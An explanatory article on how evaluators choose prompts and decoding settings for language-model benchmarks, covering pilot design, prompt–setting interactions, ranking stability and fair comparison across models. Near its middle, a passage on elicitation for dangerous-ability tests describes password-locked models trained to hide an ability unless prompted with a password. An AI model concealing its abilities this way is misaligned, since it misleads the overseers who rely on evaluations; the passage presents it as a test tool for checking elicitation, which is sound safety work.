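The pilot items need the same mix of task types as the benchmark, because a prompt can help with one type and hurt another. Suppose 80% of a benchmark is multiple choice and 20% requires written answers. Prompt A gets 80% of the multiple-choice items right and 40% of the written ones, while prompt B gets 78% and 60%. On the whole benchmark, B scores 74.4% and A scores 72%. If the benchmark file lists the multiple-choice items first and the evaluator pilots on the first 50, the pilot contains no written items, and A scores higher, 80% to 78%.

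To avoid an unrepresentative pilot sample, the evaluator can draw items at random within each task type. If a benchmark is 80% multiple-choice and 20% written, a proportional sample of 50 items would have 40 multiple-choice items and 10 written ones, but 10 items give little evidence of how well a prompt works for written answers. The evaluator can instead draw 25 of each and weight the two scores 80 to 20. Recording scores by type from the start helps reveal a poor sample, because the prompt will do much worse on one type in the main evaluation than it did in the pilot. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI evaluations, includes an item on how evaluators split their data by task type, difficulty, domain and source.

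The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three separate sets: two to five items for reading outputs by hand, a tuning set with 70 to 80% of the items, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20 to 30%. On a small benchmark, this split makes the final score much less precise. If an evaluator reports results on 125 of 500 items, a score of 70% has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 2.0 points on all 500. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. Someone choosing among a dozen prompts could use 200 items for the pilot and keep 300 for reporting, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points.

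The worked examples in a prompt need to be separate from the items used to score it. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes how the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) takes worked examples from a training set, compares techniques on a validation set and reports results on a test set. If a worked example were also a pilot item, the prompt would contain that item's answer and would look better than it is.

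### Writing the candidate prompts

Candidate prompts should differ in ways that could matter. Twelve paraphrases of one instruction vary much less than a set of prompts that differ in whether they ask for working, include worked examples, or give a strict answer format. The benchmark's official template is worth including because its score can be compared with published ones, and a short, plain prompt is worth including because of newer models.

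The pilot scores show whether the set of prompts was too narrow. If one prompt scores far above the rest, similar prompts might score even higher, so the evaluator should write a few more. If all the prompts score about the same and well below published results, they probably share a fault.

### Repairing faults before comparing scores

Evaluators should fix faults in answer extraction and length limits before choosing a prompt, because these faults affect some prompts more than others. Suppose prompt A scores 74%, with 2% of its answers unreadable or cut off, and prompt B scores 70%, with 12% unreadable or cut off. Among the remaining answers, A gets 75.5% right and B gets 79.5%. B may well be the better prompt, and the comparison so far has mostly measured how well each prompt's answers fit the extraction script and length limit. Evaluators should count the unreadable and cut-off answers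 for each prompt, read a sample of them, fix the faults, and rerun the comparison.

The Network also recommends checking that early results roughly match the developer's published scores. A large gap can mean that the server is running a degraded version of the model, for example with lower-precision weights or the wrong chat template.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorts failures by how easy they are to fix. *Spurious* failures come from bugs, refusals or formatting mistakes, and one fix works on nearly any task. *Real* failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. *Trade-offs* are failures with an easy fix on one kind of task that may cause problems on another. For example, telling an agent to check its work less stops it running out of tokens on long tasks but may lead to mistakes on short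 ones.

METR advises evaluators to fix every spurious failure, even one that first appears in the final run, by rerunning the task or counting it as a success. That makes sense for finding out what a model could do, but in an ordinary benchmark comparison it lets the evaluator improve a score after seeing it. A stricter procedure would be to list the repairable faults during the pilot, apply the same repairs to every model, and report scores with and without them. METR describes its guidelines as reasoned guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

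### GPTNT's temperature and reasoning settings

*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum et al., 2026) used preliminary runs to choose decoding settings for a benchmark based on the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. One player sees a bomb, the other has the manual, and they have to talk to each other to defuse it before a timer runs out. Models play both roles.

At temperatures of 0.3 and below, models fell into repetition loops. Parekh and colleagues therefore fixed the temperature at 0.6 for all five models, the middle of a range from 0.4 to 0.8. They used the pilot to avoid settings that broke the models rather than to find the highest-scoring one, so the choice probably did little to inflate the scores. A single temperature may still suit some models better than others.

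The scores alone would probably not have revealed the loops. GPTNT treats any model error as a decision to wait, and the timer keeps running, so a looping model would look like one that was too slow. Running out of time was already the most common way to lose. Parekh and colleagues could tell looping models from slow ones only by reading the outputs.

In the preliminary runs, models also used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about a minute on the game's timer. Parekh and colleagues effectively switched off extended reasoning and limited each turn to 1,000 tokens, partly because this also made commercial and open models easier to compare. That is reasonable for a game played in real time. They also ran a version that pauses the timer while the models write, to estimate the most the models could do without time pressure, but the token limit seems to have applied there too.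 In that version, two of the five models each defused one bomb out of ten, and the other three defused none. The models might have done better with reasoning switched back on, so these results may not show the most they can do.

### Testing prompts and settings together

It would be cheaper to choose the best prompt first and the best decoding setting afterwards. This can miss the best combination, as in this invented example:

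| Accuracy, % | 512-token limit | 4,096-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Short-answer prompt | 70 | 70 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 62 | 81 |

An evaluator who first compares the two prompts at the 512-token limit picks the short-answer prompt, then finds that raising the limit makes no difference, and ends up with a score of 70%. Running all four combinations shows that the other prompt scores 81% at the higher limit. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one choice depends on the other.

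Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, found many interactions between prompts and decoding. A *diffusion language model* starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. Filling one blank at a time is slow, so researchers have devised methods that fill several at once. Zhang and colleagues compared such methods on GSM8K using prompt templates from earlier papers. The table shows the accuracy of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct with three decoding methods and three of the templates.

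| Decoding method | Template 1 | Template 5 | Template 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 77.33 | 74.98 | 76.88 |
| Elastic-Cache | 77.10 | 76.88 | 76.35 |
| Fast-dLLM | 76.35 | 75.82 | 74.60 |

Filling one blank at a time is the most accurate method with templates 1 and 6 but the least accurate with template 5. A paper that tested only template 5 could report that both faster methods also improve accuracy.

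Across all the templates, the average *Kendall's tau* between rankings of the methods was 0.539. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.539 means about 23% of pairs switch order when the template changes. On LLaDA-1.5, a related model, tau was 0.477 and about 26% of pairs switched.

The template could also matter more than the computing effort. Zhang and colleagues wrote eight templates with the same meaning and format instructions. One reached 78.47% accuracy in an average of 48 steps, and another reached only 67.85% in 57 steps. Within each template, more steps always gave higher accuracy, but someone who compared these two results would wrongly conclude that extra steps lower accuracy.

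The effect of answer length also depended on the prompt. With templates that asked for reasoning, accuracy rose until the answer length reached about 512 tokens and then levelled off. With a template that gave no reasoning instruction, accuracy fell above 128 tokens because the model began to answer without showing its working.

Ordinary language models, which write from left to right, probably show weaker interactions between prompt and decoding settings. Zhang and colleagues also tested one such model, Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy varied much less across templates. The interaction can still be large, as it probably was for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math model, whose greedy scores differed widely between two studies. Length limits also matter far more for prompts that ask for working than for prompts that ask only for an answer.

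For commercial models that do not accept a temperature, the evaluator can cross the prompts with effort levels and length limits instead.

Every combination of prompt and decoding settings should answer the same items. If two prompts with a true accuracy of 70% are each tested on a separate random sample of 100 items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If they share the items, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the standard deviation falls to 3.2 points. To reduce run-to-run noise, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically generate five answers per question and average the scores, both when choosing techniques and in the final evaluation.

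### How often the same prompt wins

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, a 2026 study by Du, Liang and colleagues, tests how far an evaluator can trust the prompt that wins a pilot. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, varying the phrasing, the guidance on reasoning and the limits on output. Three small open models, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answered with greedy decoding. Each pilot tested all 20 of a benchmark's prompts on the same random subset of 50, 100 or 200 items. They repeated each pilot with five random seeds, as if five evaluators had run the same pilot on different items.

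The table gives results for subsets of 200 items. The rank correlation is Spearman's, averaged over all pairs of seeds. The last two columns show how many of the five seeds agreed on the most common winner and how many different winners there were.

| Model and benchmark | Rank correlation | Seeds that agreed on the best prompt | Different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
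| Mistral, MMLU | 0.60 | 1 of 5 | 5 |
| Phi, GSM8K | 0.91 | 2 of 5 | 3 |
| Phi, MMLU | 0.82 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.86 | 2 of 5 | 4 |

Two pilots with a rank correlation of 0.9 rank the 20 prompts similarly but often disagree on which is best. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, no more than three seeds agreed on the best prompt, and in 13 no more than two did. Larger subsets made the rankings more consistent but did not improve agreement on the best prompt. For Phi on GSM8K, the rank correlation rose from 0.76 with 50 items to 0.91 with 200, while the number of seeds that agreed on the best prompt stayed at two.

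Du and colleagues explain that the pilots reliably identify the bad prompts but cannot separate the good ones, whose scores are close. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose five prompts are equally good and better than the other 15, so each seed picks one of the five at random. Exactly two seeds would then pick the most common winner 67% of the time, and exactly three would do so 26% of the time. In the study, two seeds agreed in 11 of the 18 combinations (61%) and three agreed in 4 (22%).

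If this is right, the changing winner does less harm than it seems to, because any of the top five would give about the same score on new items. But it also means that evaluators should not call the winner the best prompt, or draw conclusions from how it differs from the runner-up.

The GSM8K scores are also unusually low. Even the winning prompts averaged only 23 to 37% when Du and colleagues tried them on a different subset, whereas Qwen2-7B, an earlier version of one of these models, got 83.5% on GSM8K in the experiments by Song and colleagues. Such a large gap suggests that answer extraction was faulty, the length limit was too tight, or the prompts discouraged the models from showing their working. With Qwen on 200 items, the winning prompt's score also had a standard deviation of 16 points across seeds, when the random draw of items would produce only about 3. The MMLU scores look normal,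 at 57 to 70%, and the disagreement about which prompt wins is just as strong there.

The study supports a two-round design that needs fewer answers. Since small pilots reliably identify bad prompts, the evaluator can run 20 prompts at three decoding settings on 50 items, which takes 3,000 answers, and then run the best six combinations on 200 more items, which takes 1,200. Running all 60 combinations on 250 items would take 15,000.

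### Choosing by a lower confidence bound

The obvious rule is to choose the prompt with the highest average score. Du and colleagues propose choosing the one with the highest *lower confidence bound* (LCB) instead, which subtracts a penalty for uneven results:

$$\text{LCB}_i = \bar{s}_i - z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the average score of prompt $i$ over $K$ subsets, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $z$ sets the size of the penalty. The fraction is the standard error of the average. Du and colleagues used $z = 1$.

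Suppose prompt A scores 72, 80, 68, 78 and 72 on five subsets of 100 items, and prompt B scores 71, 75, 73, 72 and 74. A has the higher average, 74 against 73, but its standard error is 2.2 and B's is 0.7. Subtracting one standard error from each average gives lower bounds of 71.8 for A and 72.3 for B, so B is the choice under the rule.

To test the rule, Du and colleagues chose a prompt using four of the five seeds, measured its accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this for each seed. On GSM8K, the lower bound did better than the average in three of the nine comparisons, worse in two and the same in four. These figures don't support their claim that it consistently did as well or better on that benchmark. The table combines the results for both benchmarks.

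| Items per subset | Lower bound did better | Did worse | Same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The average gain over all 18 comparisons is 0.4 points, but it falls slightly below zero without one comparison, Qwen on GSM8K with 50 items, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. Du and colleagues expect the rule to help most with small pilots, but five of its six gains came with the largest subsets, and four of those five were under 2 points.

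The rule probably helps little in this setting. A prompt that gets 74% of items right will have scores with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points across random subsets of 100 items, simply because the items differ, and so will any other prompt with similar accuracy. Four or five scores also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so most of the difference in spread between A and B could be luck, and the rule would penalise a prompt for an unlucky draw. The rule makes more sense when some prompts have answered far fewer items than others, since their averages are less certain, or when a prompt really is erratic, for example because it sometimes triggers a loop. If a prompt is erratic, though, it would be better to find the fault.

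When the pilot runs every prompt on the same items, choosing the prompt with the highest plain average score is reasonable, as long as the evaluator decides beforehand how to handle near-ties. For example, the evaluator could choose the official template if its average is within two points of the highest.

### Fixing the rule and freezing the result

An evaluator who looks at the results before choosing a selection rule can justify picking almost any of the leading prompts. Evaluators can prevent this by writing the rule down before they see the results.

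*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) is a strict example. It compared discussions among groups of models with real discussions among people. The researchers put 400 of the human groups in a calibration set and held back 100, using a fixed formula applied to each group's identifier so that anyone could recompute the split and no one could redraw it until it gave a convenient result. Before generating any results for the held-back groups, they registered the study publicly, including a digital fingerprint of both lists.

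Their rule allowed them to change only the temperature and the *scaffold*, the software that runs the discussion. They could tune these towards only one number, the share of groups that improved through discussion, which was 35.8% for the people in the calibration set. They chose the pair that came closest to that share, with a temperature of 1.0, and looked at no other measure until they had fixed those settings. When a pilot aims to reproduce how people or users behave, the best settings are the ones that come closest to that behaviour, not necessarily the ones with the highest score.

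The evaluator uses the rule to pick a winner, then freezes the whole configuration. Laskar and colleagues note that published evaluations rarely explain how the researchers chose their decoding parameters, so readers can't rule out tuning on the test items. The Network recommends recording every configuration tried, what changed and why, and labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. Labelled and dated logs make it easy to spot a template that changed after the first final run, which would break the freeze.

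### How a pilot can understate ability

Even after a pilot, a model can score well below what it could achieve. This matters most when the evaluator wants to measure the model's best performance, as in tests for dangerous abilities.

The pilot may try too few prompts. If prompts differ in quality with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the rough figure for layout changes on older models, the best of three prompts will be about 2 points better than the average prompt, the best of ten about 3.7, and the best of twenty about 4.5. This assumes that the pilot can identify the best prompt. With noisy scores, the gain will be smaller, and the winner's pilot score will overstate its true quality. Prompts that differ in substance can be much further apart. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that on a bracket-matching task, Gemini 2.5 Flash,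 a mid-sized model, scored 91% with a prompt that another model had learned to write through reinforcement learning, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.5% with a plain prompt. The paper stresses that these results are preliminary and come from one task and one family of models. Still, an evaluator who tried only the plain prompt could have concluded that Pro lacked a skill that a smaller model has.

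The pilot items may also differ from the main ones. A prompt that tells the model to answer in one line may do well on a pilot of short factual questions but badly on problems that need step-by-step working. METR recommends comparing the pilot and final results. A much higher pilot score, especially with different kinds of failure, suggests that the prompt fits the pilot items too closely. Evaluators can then run a less-tuned version on the final items to see whether the tuning lowered the score.

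Prompts written for older models are another cause of bias. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested prompting techniques on 218 Python functions, using 19,620 generated programs. Newer GPT models gained less from structured prompts than older ones did, or lost accuracy, while Qwen models still gained substantially from worked examples. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes a similar reversal on GSM8K across GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Its prompt told the model to act as a pure mathematical reasoning engine and forbade it to use outside knowledge, to prevent mistakes caused by everyday assumptions.

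According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed the help, but with GPT-5.5 those instructions can add noise or narrow the range of solutions the model considers. OpenAI recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result. The guide includes no measurements, but its advice fits the results on Python functions for newer GPT models. The Qwen results show that dropping detailed prompts altogether would be wrong, so a pilot should include both kinds.

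Researchers who test for dangerous abilities use the term *elicitation* for bringing out a model's full performance. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. Its checklist covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study, fixing egregious failures and trying every prompting technique that might help. It also includes reporting techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

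A low score is hard to interpret because no list of techniques can be complete. Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that a better prompting technique may overturn a negative result. METR advises evaluators to stop once they have fixed all spurious failures and have either dealt with every major type of failure, or dealt with the five most important and found new types emerging. It also asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests that another team later try to do so. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen spend more time on elicitation when a model comes from an unfamiliar family, when new techniques appear, or when early tests suggest that the model may surpass the previous best.

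Evaluators can also test the pilot on a model whose abilities they know. METR suggests running the whole procedure on a reference model and checking that the score is about right, or using a *password-locked* model. Such a model has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. *The Elicitation Game* uses these models to measure how well different elicitation techniques work. If a pilot cannot bring out the locked model's hidden ability, a low score for another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it.

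## Choosing prompts when several models are compared

A prompt tuned on one model usually works better for that model than for the others, so using it for all of them favours the tuned model. Adding test items makes the comparison more precise but does not remove this advantage. Evaluators can instead choose a shared prompt without tuning it on any one model, find the best prompt for each model, average over many prompts, or report each model's worst result across prompts. The choice among these methods can change which model ranks first, even on the same data.

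### How the choice of prompt tilts a comparison

Suppose an evaluator has two candidate prompts. Prompt 1 gives model A a score of 70 and model B a score of 66. Prompt 2 gives A 64 and B 69.

| Rule | A | B | Leader | What the scores estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the prompt on A (prompt 1) | 70 | 66 | A by 4 | Performance in a product that uses prompt 1 |
| Pick the prompt on B (prompt 2) | 64 | 69 | B by 5 | Performance in a product that uses prompt 2 |
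| Best prompt for each model | 70 | 69 | A by 1 | Each model's best performance |
| Average over both prompts | 67 | 67.5 | B by 0.5 | Performance over the prompts people write |
| Worst prompt for each model | 64 | 66 | B by 2 | What a user gets with an unlucky wording |

Picking the prompt with the higher average across the two models doesn't remove the bias. Prompt 1 averages 68 and prompt 2 averages 66.5, so the evaluator would pick prompt 1 and A would lead by 4 points again. A's score changes by 6 points between the prompts and B's by only 3, so the choice depends mostly on A's results.

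The size of the tilt depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries and on whether the same prompts suit both models. Suppose each of $k$ prompts moves a model's score by an amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the movements of the two models have correlation $r$. The best prompt for A raises A's score by about $c_k s$ above its average over prompts, where $c_k$ is the expected highest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. The same prompt raises B's score by only $r\,c_k s$. On average, A therefore gains an unearned lead of

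$$(1 - r)\,c_k\,s$$

For ten prompts, $c_k$ is 1.54. With the earlier figure of 2.4 points for layout changes, the lead is 3.7 points if the prompts affect the two models independently, and 1.8 points if their effects on the two models have a correlation of 0.5. The lead disappears only if the same prompts suit both models equally well.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) used automatic search methods to tune prompts for chess puzzles on seven current models, then ran each model's best prompt unchanged on the other models. Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the new model's score, 16 lowered it and 2 left it the same. The prompt tuned on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gave that model the largest gain in the study but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, a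 model that only chooses among the legal moves, raised the scores of all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 points. A prompt tuned on one model can therefore help other models, but the evaluator has to run it on them to find out.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found a stronger effect on classification tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Four prompts tuned on Gemma 3 12B significantly improved its accuracy on the group of items it had handled worst. None of the four gains held on GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts caused significant losses on at least one of those models. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the search had fitted the prompts to Gemma, because choosing prompts that scored well by luck could explain gains that shrink towards zero on another model, but could not easily explain significant losses.

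### One shared prompt

Giving every model the same prompt suits a team that wants to put a new model into an existing product without rewriting the product's instructions. HELM's developers, quoted by Aali and colleagues, chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that do not need "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that needs special wording to do well is worse, and its benchmark score should reflect that. A shared prompt also needs few model runs, since each model answers each item once, and other evaluators can easily reuse it.

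A comparison based on one shared prompt may not hold for any other prompt. An evaluator who chooses the prompt before seeing any scores cannot use those scores to favour a model, but the prompt may still suit one model better than another. If prompt effects are independent between models and have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the choice of prompt alone gives the gap between two models a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Everyone who reuses the prompt will get the same error, so their agreement will look like confirmation.

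Benchmark developers sometimes use each model's official prompt instead. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares 55 models that search text collections. Only 20 have an official prompt for queries, and the benchmark applies each model's prompt unchanged to all 551 tasks. *HAKARI-Bench* acknowledges that this may be unfair to models designed to receive a different instruction for each type of task. But searching for a prompt for each task would give those models an advantage over the 35 that take no prompt. The official prompt is a sensible default for estimating what a user gets by following the documentation, but each model's developer chose it, probably with some tuning.

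### The best prompt for each model

A company that will tune its prompt after choosing a model needs to know how well each model does after tuning. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation that measures this *application-centric*, and one that holds the prompt fixed *model-centric*. The researchers, from Stanford University and the software company SAP, tuned instructions separately for five unnamed models released in 2024. They used three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own tasks, such as answering questions about product documentation.

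The average Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after tuning was 0.23, so roughly four of the ten pairs of models switched order. Tau varied widely between tasks. It was 0.95 on sorting user requests into three categories and −0.40 on answering customers' questions as a consultant. These figures probably overstate the effect of tuning, because Sadjoli and colleagues ran each search only once and five models with close scores can change order by chance. They also tested no reasoning models.

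Aali and colleagues applied the same five prompting methods to every model and found that using each model's best method could shrink or widen the leader's margin. Averaged over seven benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 6 points with HELM's baseline prompt and by 3 points when each model used its best method. On GPQA alone, o3 Mini's lead grew from 0.6 points to 4.3. Fair tuning also needn't take much compute. The average score across models rose from 60.5% with the baseline prompt to 66.2% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and automatic search reached only 66.3%.

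This rule works only if the evaluator searches equally hard for every model. At the same standard deviation of 2.4 points, a developer who tries twenty prompts on its own model and three on a rival's would give its own model an advantage of about 2.5 points. Equal effort means using the same starting prompt, search method, number of candidate prompts and number of pilot items for each model. Aali and colleagues warn that prompt tuning could encourage developers to game leaderboards if evaluators don't report how much searching they did.

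Equal effort on prompts can still improve some models much more than others. Lesort and colleagues started every model from the same one-sentence instruction and applied the same search methods, up to six per model. The table shows the percentage of chess puzzles that three of the models each solved.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best search result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 |
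| Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9 | 32.7 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.7 (no improvement) |

Flash Lite started behind both other models and finished ahead of them. This may be because worked examples help more when a model does little reasoning of its own. With the starting prompt, Flash Lite wrote only about 14 tokens per move, while Luna wrote about 1,500 and Muse Spark about 8,200. The new ranking might therefore not hold if all three models reasoned at length. The larger Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new instructions, and its style may also have suited a model from the same family. That can't explain most of the gain, because a method that only added worked examples and used no prompt-writing model raised Flash Lite's score by 6.1 points.

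The evaluator also needs to compute each best-prompt score again on the reporting set, because a winning pilot score tends to be too high.

### What happens when only one model gets its best prompt

Leaderboards often fall between these two rules. MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models, runs each model with one prompt per task, which either the benchmark or the model's developer supplies. *One prompt is not enough* tested how much a developer could gain by choosing the prompt. It ran six small open models on 11 datasets, with about 40 machine-written prompts for each, and ranked the models by their combined places across the datasets.

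With the default prompts, bge-large ranked fifth of the six models. It rose to third when it got its best prompts and the other five kept their defaults. In a more extreme test, the researchers gave one model its best prompts and all the others their worst. Every model could reach first place this way, including bge-small, which had been last. Developers can't do this on a public leaderboard, because each sets only its own model's prompts, but a developer who publishes its own comparison table controls every prompt in it.

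The rise from fifth to third probably overstates the effect of tuning a little, because the study chose the best prompts using the same scores that determined the ranking. Part of the rise may also correct for unfair default prompts, which gave the bge models unusually low scores on three of the datasets. Most models instead had published scores above the median for their own prompts. The researchers point out that this can happen without any intention to cheat, if a developer reports the prompt that worked best during development.

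### The average over many prompts

Averaging over prompts suits an evaluator who wants to know how models do with users' own prompts. The evaluator doesn't pick a single prompt, so the choice can't favor one model. Each prompt's error also has less effect on the result as the number of prompts grows. In the earlier calculation, the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 3.4 points with one random prompt and 1.1 points when averaged over ten.

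*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires prompts that are averaged together to measure the same thing, so the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and marking method must stay the same. Averaging over wordings does not reduce the effect of choices that stay fixed, such as the temperature or the marking method, so evaluators should vary those separately and report how much the result changes.

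An average can also hide a reversal. In the example with two prompts, 67 against 67.5 looks like a tie, although one model is clearly ahead under each prompt. *Measured or Real?* found a much larger case on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored models under 16 combinations of wording and option order, once without worked examples and once with two. Without examples, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points. With two examples, Qwen led by 16.6 points. The average put Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which describes neither situation. Across four benchmarks, the paper found 16 such reversals, and the average named a single winner in 15 of them. (Llama's drop on ARC came from the format of the examples, and it disappeared when the researchers presented them as earlier turns in a conversation.)

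The paper recommends deciding before the analysis which prompt features to average over. Evaluators should average over a feature if they will not mention it in the published result and any version could replace another, as with wording and option order. If they will name the feature in the result, as in "two-shot accuracy", they should report each version separately. In doubtful cases, separate reporting is safer, because separating two settings that agree loses only some precision.

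Two models can have the same average score even if one varies much more from prompt to prompt. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *Sharpe score*, which combines the average with the variation between templates. It rewards consistency, but a reader can't tell from the combined number whether a model has a low average or varies a lot between templates. Reporting the average and the standard deviation separately gives more information.

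### The worst case

Some users will phrase a request in a way that a model handles badly, and they usually have no test set that would reveal this. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that evaluators should report the worst result over equivalent wordings as a lower bound on performance. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small set of general user requests and measured how often each model's answer beat GPT-4 Turbo's, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. To calculate the worst score, they took the least successful of the eleven wordings of each request (the original and its ten paraphrases) and averaged over requests. The table shows four of the seven models.

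| Model | Average win rate, % | Worst win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 31.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 29.2 | 9.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.8 | 4.2 |
| ChatGPT | 20.0 | 5.4 |

Gemma leads on average score and Llama on worst-case score, and Mistral and ChatGPT also switch order between the two measures. The wordings that caused the low scores differed between models. Even among the three Llama models, only 2% of requests had the same worst wording for all three, so an evaluator can't find the worst prompt on one model and reuse it for the others.

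The minimum is a noisy statistic, and it falls as the evaluator tries more wordings. Suppose each answer either wins or loses, and a model has a 30% chance of winning on any request, however it is worded. The chance that it wins with all eleven wordings of a request is about 0.000002, so its worst-case score would be almost zero even though wording has no effect on it. The judge in the real study gave graded scores, and the measured ranges were much narrower than this, but some of the gap between average and worst probably comes from randomness. Evaluators can reduce this noise by sampling several answers per wording before taking the minimum. They also need to use the same number of wordings for every model. If a rare failure is merely annoying, they can use a low percentile instead, which is more stable than the minimum.

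### Estimating the whole distribution with PromptEval

A model's average, best and worst scores all come from the distribution of its scores over many prompts. Measuring this distribution directly takes a lot of computation, since running 100 prompt templates on the roughly 14,000 items of MMLU requires about 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces *PromptEval*, which estimates the distribution from a small share of these combinations of prompts and items.

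The method assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on how easy the prompt makes the task and how difficult the item is. If $\theta_i$ is the easiness of prompt $i$ and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of item $j$, then

$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

A prompt with easiness 1 gives a 73% chance of a correct answer on an item with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item with difficulty 2. A prompt with easiness 0 gives chances of 50% and 12% on the same items. Educational testers use the same formula, the *Rasch model*, to separate students' ability from the difficulty of questions.

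PromptEval works in three steps:

1. It picks a sample of cells from the grid. At each step, it takes one of the prompts with the fewest answers so far and gives it one of the least-used items that it has not yet seen. This keeps the answers evenly spread over prompts and items.
2. It finds the easiness and difficulty values that best fit the marks. In the more accurate versions, it predicts a prompt's easiness from features of its text, so that similar prompts share evidence.
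3. It estimates each prompt's score by combining the real marks with predictions for the items that the prompt has not seen.

The last step uses the formula

$$\hat{S}_i = \lambda_i\,\bar{y}_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\bar{p}_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of items that the model has answered under prompt $i$, $\bar{y}_i$ is its average mark on them, and $\bar{p}_i$ is its average predicted chance on the rest. Suppose an MMLU subject has 250 items and the evaluator spreads 800 answers over 100 prompts, so that each prompt gets eight items. Under one prompt, the model gets six of its eight right, or 75%. Results from the other prompts show that these eight items were easy, and the predicted average for the remaining 242 is 60%. The estimate is 0.032 × 75 + 0.968 × 60, or about 60.5%. A plain average of the eight marks would have overstated this prompt's score by more than 14 points.

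An evaluator can then use the part of the distribution that fits the target. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user with no prompting experience might get. In their tests, 200 answers were usually enough to estimate the median accurately, which is about 0.8% of the grid for an average MMLU subject. Estimating the extremes takes more answers. They estimate that accurate results across 100 templates take as much computation as two to four ordinary single-prompt runs, at least 96% less than running every template in full.

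Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU and found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template when they averaged over subjects. Its lead was large enough that any of the four rules would pick it. Rankings were less stable in a test of four similar models, where 36% of the judge prompts they tried changed the ranking.

The formula gives each prompt a single easiness value, so it can't represent a prompt that helps with written answers but hurts on multiple choice. Fitting each task type separately largely avoids this problem. The estimates also apply only to the prompts in the pool, which the evaluator still has to choose well. The method assumes that this pool is fixed, so it doesn't cover a search that keeps adding variations on the best prompts.

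### Choosing under one prompt and deploying under another

A mismatch between the evaluation prompt and the deployed one can lead a team to choose the wrong models. Ariel and colleagues measured the resulting loss for a team that can use step-by-step reasoning for only a third of its models and wants to give it to those that gain most. The gain depends on whether the baseline is a *requested* direct answer or a *forced* one, which is cut off after a few words.

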